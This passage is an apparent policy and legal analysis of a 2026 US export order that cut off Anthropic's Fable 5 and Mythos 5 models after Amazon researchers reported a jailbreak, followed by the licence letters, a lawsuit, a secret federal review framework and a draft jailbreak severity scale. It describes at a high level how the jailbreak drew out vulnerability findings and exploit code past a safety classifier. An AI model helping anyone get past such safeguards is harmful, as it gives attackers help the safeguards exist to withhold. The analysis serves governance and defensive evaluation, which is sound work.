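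*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Either the place or the person could therefore trigger the requirement. Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer in Seattle use Fable 5, because she is a foreign person. If hosted access is an export, as the letter assumed, it would also have needed one to send an answer to an American on a business trip to Paris, because Paris is a foreign destination. Only US citizens, green-card holders and protected persons inside the United States, along with American organisations, could have kept using the models as before. The order had no end date and did not affect Anthropic's other models.

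The letter cited the two legal grounds described in the previous section and said the government saw a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. It did not say what had created that risk, so Anthropic had to infer from conversations that the Amazon jailbreak was the reason. The letter explained how to apply for a licence and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for not complying. Under the 2018 act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

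### Why everyone lost access

The order still allowed US citizens in the United States to use Fable 5, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't establish citizenship, and an internet address gives at best a rough location. With hundreds of millions of users, any rough check would have let many foreign nationals through, and each one could have been a violation. Anthropic therefore switched the model off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

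Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used Mythos 5, but vetting a company doesn't reveal the citizenship of each of its engineers. Every partner would have had to check the citizenship of its own staff before anyone logged in again. Anthropic also had many foreign-born employees who needed the models for their work, and the order covered those who were foreign nationals.

Officials had demanded earlier that day that Anthropic take the models down, although export law gave Commerce no power to order that for American users. This outcome matched their demand, whether or not they planned it. The order also cut off allies. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

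### The government's case

David Sacks made most of the administration's public argument for the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a grave jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" and presented the export order as a reluctant last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

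Officials also responded to the complaint that they had singled out one company, telling Axios that other developers' models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, what the Amazon researchers extracted matters less than the model behind the safeguards. Fable 5 is the Mythos model with a filter in front of it, and a small hole in the filter might lead to a larger one. Many of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, so an official who believed this had a reason to act before anyone demonstrated the worst case.

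Trust between Anthropic and the government had already weakened. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users and told officials afterwards. The National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This makes it more plausible that the Amazon report prompted the order but was not its only cause.

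Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at the House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged to CAISI, the model-testing centre elsewhere in Commerce. He also defended the lack of an interagency review, saying that an is-informed letter doesn't require one.

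Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter. That doesn't disprove Kessler's account, since the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and had known about Mythos-class models since April. Kessler's account is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI, which Kessler credited with the assessment, held that view on 12 June, it thought well of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. But Anthropic doesn't date the tests, so CAISI may have formed its view later. The Wall Street Journal gives another account, repeated by the Washington Examiner, in which Bessent and other officials reportedly met Jassy and decided to cut off access, and President Trump signed off soon afterwards.

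### What Anthropic tested and changed

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On Monday the company's staff met officials at Commerce, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal that included a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. If both reports are right, the government dropped its demand for safeguards nobody could bypass and moved to terms Anthropic could meet.

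Anthropic checked whether the Amazon results depended on Fable 5 by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

This is strong evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave an attacker nothing new. A Chinese military hacker who wanted that help could have got it from a Chinese model. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because the tests covered only what the researchers had obtained, and someone who kept using the same technique might have obtained more. Anthropic says that the technique did not expose any ability unique to Mythos and reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company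 had an interest in that conclusion, but Moussouris, who had read the report, also thought the government had overreacted to it.

Anthropic still added a new safety classifier, which it trained with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a jailbreak that nobody has reported yet.

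The new classifier also produces more false alarms, mainly in routine coding and debugging. For example, a programmer might ask why a program crashes on a malformed file, which is close to what an attacker would ask. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. For the tasks in the Amazon report, the fix may therefore have mainly changed which model answers, rather than what a user can learn. It would be most useful against someone who tried to extend the technique to abilities that only the Mythos model has.

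### The letters of 26 and 30 June

In his second letter, to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic therefore no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign-national staff or to its own foreign-national employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

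Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards and the complaint had been about a gap in Fable 5's. This was probably because the government could name and check the organisations using Mythos 5, but could not check hundreds of millions of individual accounts. The exemption for foreign employees also meant that partners did not have to sort their staff by citizenship, which they could not have done quickly. As Tech Policy Press observes, the letter dealt explicitly with deemed exports. By exempting foreign employees, Commerce kept to its position that their use of the model would otherwise need a licence.

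The third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a public post in which Lutnick referred to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models and declared the controls of 12 June withdrawn. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter, quote him as crediting Anthropic with steps taken "in close coordination with the US government". According to DW, he said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

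Anthropic published its own, longer list of four commitments the same day:

- When a new model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, designated government partners get early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also hand over its threat reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse.
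- Dedicated Anthropic teams will work on research priorities shared with the government, and the company will provide computing power for government testing.
- The company will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Most of these promises are imprecise. Anthropic did not say how early the access would be, how quickly it would report a jailbreak or how much computing power it would provide. It called the fourth item voluntary. But Lutnick had tied the order's withdrawal to the promises, so breaking one could bring back the licence requirement. Commerce would decide whether Anthropic had broken a promise.

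Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for the other domestic and international Glasswing partners. It was doing so even though the order had ended and it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

### Ways to contest such an order

A company that receives an is-informed letter can apply for the licence, negotiate or sue.

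The official procedure is to apply to BIS for a licence, which companies must do electronically through a system called SNAP-R. BIS keeps information about applications confidential unless senior officials approve its release. The procedure suits a transaction with a known buyer, such as giving one foreign bank access to Mythos 5, but not a consumer service, because Anthropic could not describe hundreds of millions of users on an application form. The presumption of denial in section 744.22 would also have counted against an application.

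Negotiation worked within three weeks, but Anthropic had to negotiate without knowing what would satisfy the government. The House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June also asked what criteria Commerce would use to rescind the requirement or grant a licence, how long a decision would take, and who in the administration would make it. The members, whose questions were published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, wanted answers by 26 June. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic on 26 June referred to "appropriate safeguards" without defining them. Negotiation is also open only to the company that received the order. Its customers cannot take part, though they may lose just as much.

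Congress has given export controls unusual protection in the courts. Someone who objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, unsupported by evidence or made without a required procedure. Section 4821 of title 50, part of the 2018 export control act, exempts functions carried out under that 2018 act from those provisions and from the usual rules on public notice and comment. A judge therefore can't use the ordinary standard to decide whether the Amazon report justified the order.

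A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but the first argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on Commerce's export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that Commerce had plainly violated a clear and specific statutory limit, and refused an injunction. The Supreme Court described this kind of review in similarly narrow terms in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

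This affects which objections to the June letter are useful in court. The critics have the better reading of the word "export", but a judge might find the question too unsettled to call Commerce's reading a plain violation. The objection based on the protection for informational materials fits the test better, because that protection is an express prohibition. A challenger would still have to persuade the judge that a model's answers are informational materials and defeat the letter's other legal ground.

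Constitutional claims are easier to bring to court, since judges generally hear them unless Congress has clearly excluded them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The reporters add that it might not survive a First Amendment challenge, because earlier decisions treated published computer code as protected speech. Those decisions don't settle the question, however, because a hosted model's code and weights are not published.

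Some critics want Congress to require stronger review. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a statutory agency that could restrict a model only after an independently validated finding and a written determination. Its orders would be subject to court review and would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. This process would have forced the government to put its evidence in writing, but it might have been too slow for an official who believed that attackers could use the jailbreak that weekend, unless the law also allowed a short emergency order.

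### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, challenged the June order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Anthropic did not sue over the order, although it was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation in court.

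Legion LegalTech asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and argued that the order went beyond the export control act. It also made the informational-materials argument in its complaint, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because competitors would keep advancing while its developers waited. Anthropic, which was not a party, pointed to an earlier statement when asked about the case, thanking the administration for its partnership in resolving the matter.

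The order ended a week after Legion filed, and the company then dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed the dismissal on 31 July. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion might have tried to continue, since Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but a small company has little reason to pay for further litigation once it has its tools back.

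### Where the process failed

The first failure was that the government and Anthropic had not agreed, before Fable 5's release, on what kind of finding would justify pulling the model. The government had tested the model's safeguards and knew the launch date. Anthropic had said openly that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so it treated the discovery of one within two days as expected, but the government responded to it as an emergency.

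Amazon's finding then reached the Treasury Secretary through a conversation about another subject, although the engineers who could judge it were at Anthropic and CAISI. There was no common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so people could interpret the same few outputs as either routine debugging or a weapon. Anthropic has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It is also creating a team to monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock, which suggests that its handling of reports had been too slow or too informal.

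On 12 June the government gave Anthropic a deadline without giving it the evidence. The company wrote that evening that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It had to guess what the problem was, so it could not fix it. If the officials' account is right, Anthropic also made a mistake by defending the model for hours when it could have paused it voluntarily and kept control of the timing.

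The order divided users by nationality, but Anthropic did not record nationality, so the order also blocked American users, along with allied testers who were looking for the kind of weakness that worried the government. Two weeks later, Commerce had to exempt foreign employees so that American companies could use Mythos 5.

The reasons for restoring access were as unclear as the reasons for the order. After the second letter, Axios wrote that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Just Security had suggested in June that Commerce publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models might face the same treatment. In mid-July, members of Congress were still asking Kessler what the decision was based on. Because Legion's case ended when access returned, no court has decided whether Commerce has the power to send such letters,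 and the department can send another.

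## Deciding which models are restricted

The June letter named two models but gave no test that other developers could apply to their own. Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter". Officials told Axios at the time that other companies' models did not meet the threshold set by Mythos, but they did not say what that threshold was. To treat developers alike, a government has to measure the computing used to train a model, what the model can do, or how well its safeguards work.

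### Computing, capability and safeguards

The amount of computing used in training is the easiest criterion to measure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the model's weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13), or roughly 10^26, operations.

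The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that laws in California and New York, and a bill Illinois had just passed, use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The deleted US export entry for model weights used the same figure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, which the model in this example would reach with a tenth of the text. A government can publish such a threshold without helping an attacker, and a start-up can see that it is far below it.

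Measuring what a model can do addresses the actual worry more directly. Testers give the model tasks, such as turning a known flaw into a working exploit, and count its successes, as in the Firefox test of Mythos Preview. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* presents this kind of benchmark as a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

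But nobody can test a model until it exists, and the result depends partly on the testers' tools. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* describes a June paper in which models' success at breaking into computer systems varied with both the model and its "scaffolding", the software that lets it run commands and plan its next step. A model that falls below the threshold in March could exceed it in April because somebody has written better scaffolding.

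A test of safeguards measures what a determined user can get from the product on sale. A capability test of the underlying model can't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because the two differ only in their safeguards. If the government judges safeguards, a developer can make a powerful model acceptable by improving them instead of withholding the model. But the result of a safeguard test may not stay valid for long, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5.

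### The test in Executive Order 14409

The executive order of 2 June uses measured capability to decide which models are covered. Section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at writing software exploits would fall below the threshold.

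The section then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both and objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take extra time, which could be a problem when the government has a model for at most 30 days.

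The benchmark is kept secret with good reason. If the tasks were public, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could see which abilities the government fears most. But secrecy also prevents developers from working out for themselves whether a model qualifies. Section 3(b) therefore calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask about a model while they are still building it. Latham & Watkins suggest that developers of large models with cyber skills contact the agencies early.

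The framework also lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins point out that this is earlier than a public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March, government access could start on 30 January. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the draft that President Trump refused to sign in May allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

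The order also doesn't provide for what happens if the testers find something alarming. Designating a model as covered doesn't by itself prohibit anything, so the government would have to ask the developer to hold the model back or use another legal power. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute, and the order cites none.

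Ten days after the order, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). In strictly legal terms this goes too far, because section 3(c) limits how anyone may read section 3, while section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export control.

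Conner's argument is stronger on how much freedom developers have in practice. OpenAI limited access to its June model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release, which followed the next day. A developer that disagrees with a designation also has little recourse, because under section 5(c) the order gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government.

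### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Those present included Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026), as well as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

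Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed that day. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The classified benchmark may settle some of this for developers that take part. Still, the framework's wording is broader than the order's cyber test, and the order doesn't mention closed source.

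During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs in detail who uses it, and limits employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework affects how a company uses its unreleased models internally, which many earlier proposals for governing AI ignored. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and have asked companies for models as close to release as possible. This lets them test almost the same product customers will get, but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems they find.

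Accounts differ on whether smaller developers were included. Forlini's sources said that smaller companies attended on 4 August, while Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. There was more than one meeting, so these accounts may not conflict.

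Smaller developers object that they can't plan around rules they haven't read. Companies that work with open-weight models told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Some also fear that customers will prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved". This fear seems justified in the case of banks. PYMNTS expects them to ask whether a model was eligible for government review, whether the developer submitted it and what changed afterwards, and a small developer that never had the chance to submit its model would have no good answer. However, a company outside the framework avoids the delay and the security requirements, which could help it catch up.

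According to Mitchell, officials have given two reasons for secrecy, which are national security and that the document is still evolving. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that the order doesn't require publication. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Chilson seems right about most of the details the press has reported. An attacker would gain little from knowing how a developer applies for review or which agencies take part, although the rules for storing a model might help a thief.

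More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Others have tried to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Two weeks later the group had 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything except a few names.

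Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to release the key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. The refusal, dated 30 October, included an index of the withheld records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

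The government said that disclosing those seven pages could cause "grave damage to national security". To withhold them, it also relied on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and on an exemption for internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. The exemption's protection for deliberations fits a draft better than a framework the White House has called complete, but its protection for presidential communications may still apply. The only record the government listed on the framework's legal authority was a 24 May draft of the executive order. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the grounds for withholding the pages as of early November.

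The public has also lost a source of information about what models can do. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

A test of safeguards needs a way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. On 30 June Anthropic proposed four criteria for this:

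- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and other public models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill a person who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
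- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers may raise a provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the technique has uncovered one very dangerous flaw, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others.

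A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have been serious. Today the same result would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. A flaw's base score in that system stays the same over time, whereas a jailbreak's score would need regular review as other models improve.

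Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for comments. It does not seem to have published a finished version since, and its page still described the scale that way in late November. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

This table uses the June jailbreak to show how the criteria work. The author chose the ratings as an illustration, using only the public facts about the Amazon report. They do not come from Anthropic, Amazon or the government.

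| Criterion | Public facts | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Three other models found the same vulnerabilities; all eight that Anthropic tried wrote the same exploit code | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique found several vulnerabilities and could probably be tried on other code | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | The process had several stages, but in one case the model wrote exploit code | Medium |
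| Discoverability | Researchers found it within two days but reported it privately | Low to medium |

On these ratings the jailbreak is CJS-0, because scoring stops when capability gain is rated zero. Discoverability is the hardest factor to rate. Under the draft, a private report from a trusted source can justify a zero, but if one team found the technique in two days, another could also find it.

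An official who supported the June order would probably dispute the zero for capability gain, because the technique might have obtained more from Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did. If that score were higher, the other three ratings would count too. The criteria would have narrowed the argument to a question that testers could investigate.

Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit writing even when other models can do it, so under the company's own rules the exploit code in the Amazon report was a safeguard failure, although it rated CJS-0 on the scale. A government could reasonably care about both the failure and the rating, since a small failure may warn of a larger one. It would have to tell developers in advance which of the two would lead it to restrict a model.

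### Where each test goes wrong

Each method can restrict something harmless. A very large model trained mainly on video could take more than 10^26 operations to train without being any good at hacking. If a government judges models by their safeguards and insists on very few jailbreaks, it pushes developers to block more of ordinary users' debugging and other routine work.

A capability test has a similar problem, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. If the benchmark counted every vulnerability a model found, ordinary programming assistants would be restricted too. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by blocking only "high-uplift" searches, those for flaws that other widely available models can't find. A government could count only such flaws in its benchmark, but it would have to keep testing other developers' models to know what they can find.

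The opposite mistake is to restrict one model for something that weaker models can already do. If the threshold were the ability to write the exploit code in the Amazon report, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 would meet it. Restricting only Fable 5 would then inconvenience its users without stopping an attacker, who could switch to another model.

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as models improve, because more of them pass it. The government can raise the threshold or use a relative standard such as "state-of-the-art", the phrase in the reported framework. Under a relative standard, a model may stop being covered when a better one appears, even though it is as capable as before. Lifting the restriction makes sense if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but less sense if the only other models with that ability are also restricted, because freeing the older model would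 give everyone access to it. Officials therefore need to know which models the public can use, as well as which one is best.

### Whether open-weight models are covered

Testing safeguards is of little use for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. A capability test works, but to restrict such a model, a government has to test it before the developer publishes the weights. That requires the developer's cooperation or a law.

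The framework of 1 August leaves out open-weight models. According to Axios, it says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), defends the exemption, arguing that identical treatment would create paperwork without equal protection. This is convincing for models already public, but much less so for an unreleased American model, because the government can still test it and ask for changes.

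The framework can do even less about Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The framework depends on voluntary cooperation, and Chinese developers have little reason to show the NSA an unreleased model. If it covered American open-weight models but not Chinese ones, a customer who disliked the delay could download a Chinese model instead.

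Officials may still extend the framework. Mitchell reported that on 4 August they told companies they were considering it. Later that month, PYMNTS relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models once they reached frontier level. The White House does not appear to have announced the change. The only version of the framework in the October index is dated 31 July, before these reports. However, Protect Democracy had asked for the text completed by 1 August, so the index might omit a later revision. On the public evidence, open-weight models remain outside the framework.

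## Choosing which organisations get access first

Executive Order 14409 leaves developers, working with the federal government, to choose who may use a model while it is withheld from the public, but sets out no procedure for choosing. So far, who makes the final decision has depended on the kind of control. The Commerce Department decided who could use Mythos 5 while Anthropic needed a licence. Officials approved each customer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although no law required OpenAI to let them. Since August, Google and Anthropic appear to have chosen the first users of their restricted models themselves, but how much influence officials had isn't public.

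### The GPT-5.6 preview

Sol was the strongest of the three versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much output. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but didn't assemble a complete one by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below the most serious level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

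Before the launch, OpenAI told officials about its plans and the models' capabilities, and the officials asked it to start with a small release. On 26 June, it released all three versions, including the cheapest, to only a few partners. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) put the number at about 20.

OpenAI's public statement was vague about who chose the partners. It described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only told officials their names. But Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The memo is probably the better evidence, because Altman was telling employees how the arrangement would work. The partners'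 names are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what they had in common.

The partners also served as testers, because OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards would get in the way of legitimate work. Outside specialists kept trying to break the safeguards during the preview. A list of partners chosen for testing should include customers who do varied, ordinary work, while one chosen for defence would favour security teams. OpenAI didn't explain how it balanced these two aims.

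OpenAI complained that such a process kept its best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders, and said it should not become "the long-term default". It accepted the process because it thought this was the surest way to achieve a broad release within weeks. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### The Mythos 5 list

The list for Mythos 5 was longer and was based on choices Anthropic had already made. Anthropic worked with existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government for several weeks before announcing Project Glasswing's June expansion to organisations in more than fifteen countries. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos 5 went first to users who already had Mythos Preview.

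When Commerce relaxed its export order on 26 June, it cleared more than 100 US organisations, which Anthropic described as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", the Associated Press reported. Commerce probably shortened Anthropic's list instead of writing a new one, since Anthropic said four days later that it was still working with the government on access for its other domestic and international partners. If so, some American partners had to wait along with the foreign ones, and the government gave no public reason for clearing some American partners before others.

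The two lists of 26 June also had different legal force. OpenAI would have annoyed officials by adding a twenty-first customer without asking, but it would not have violated an export order. Anthropic, however, would have risked the penalties for exporting without a licence if it had given Mythos 5 to an organisation outside the annex to Commerce's letter. That risk ended when Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June.

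### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the administration announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June executive order had told the Treasury to form. According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle collects vulnerability reports from many industries, prioritises them and coordinates checks on them. It then passes information about threats and fixes to defenders in government and private companies. The Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA built it with open-source software partners and companies that run critical infrastructure. It relies on existing government powers and funding, and was already taking in reports when it was announced.

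One aim of a clearinghouse is to reduce duplicate scanning. If 40 companies use a frontier model to check the same encryption library, they may all find the same flaw and send 40 reports to the library's few maintainers. A clearinghouse can assign the scan to one company and send the maintainers a single report.

The Gold Eagle announcement does not mention choosing who may use a model. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats early access to models as a separate part of the executive order, unaffected by Gold Eagle's launch. Inside Privacy, a legal publication, notes that the order calls for "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators.

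### Does the government approve the lists?

Three days after the announcement, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, which developers had previously decided. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC's source expected Gold Eagle to put the White House in charge of approving which companies get new models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part is voluntary.

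The official's denial was about releases, whereas the sources' claim was about customers. A government could leave a developer free to release a model and still object to particular customers. In June the government did approve customers, by name in the annex to Commerce's letter and one at a time according to Altman, so CNBC's sources seem right about what had just happened.

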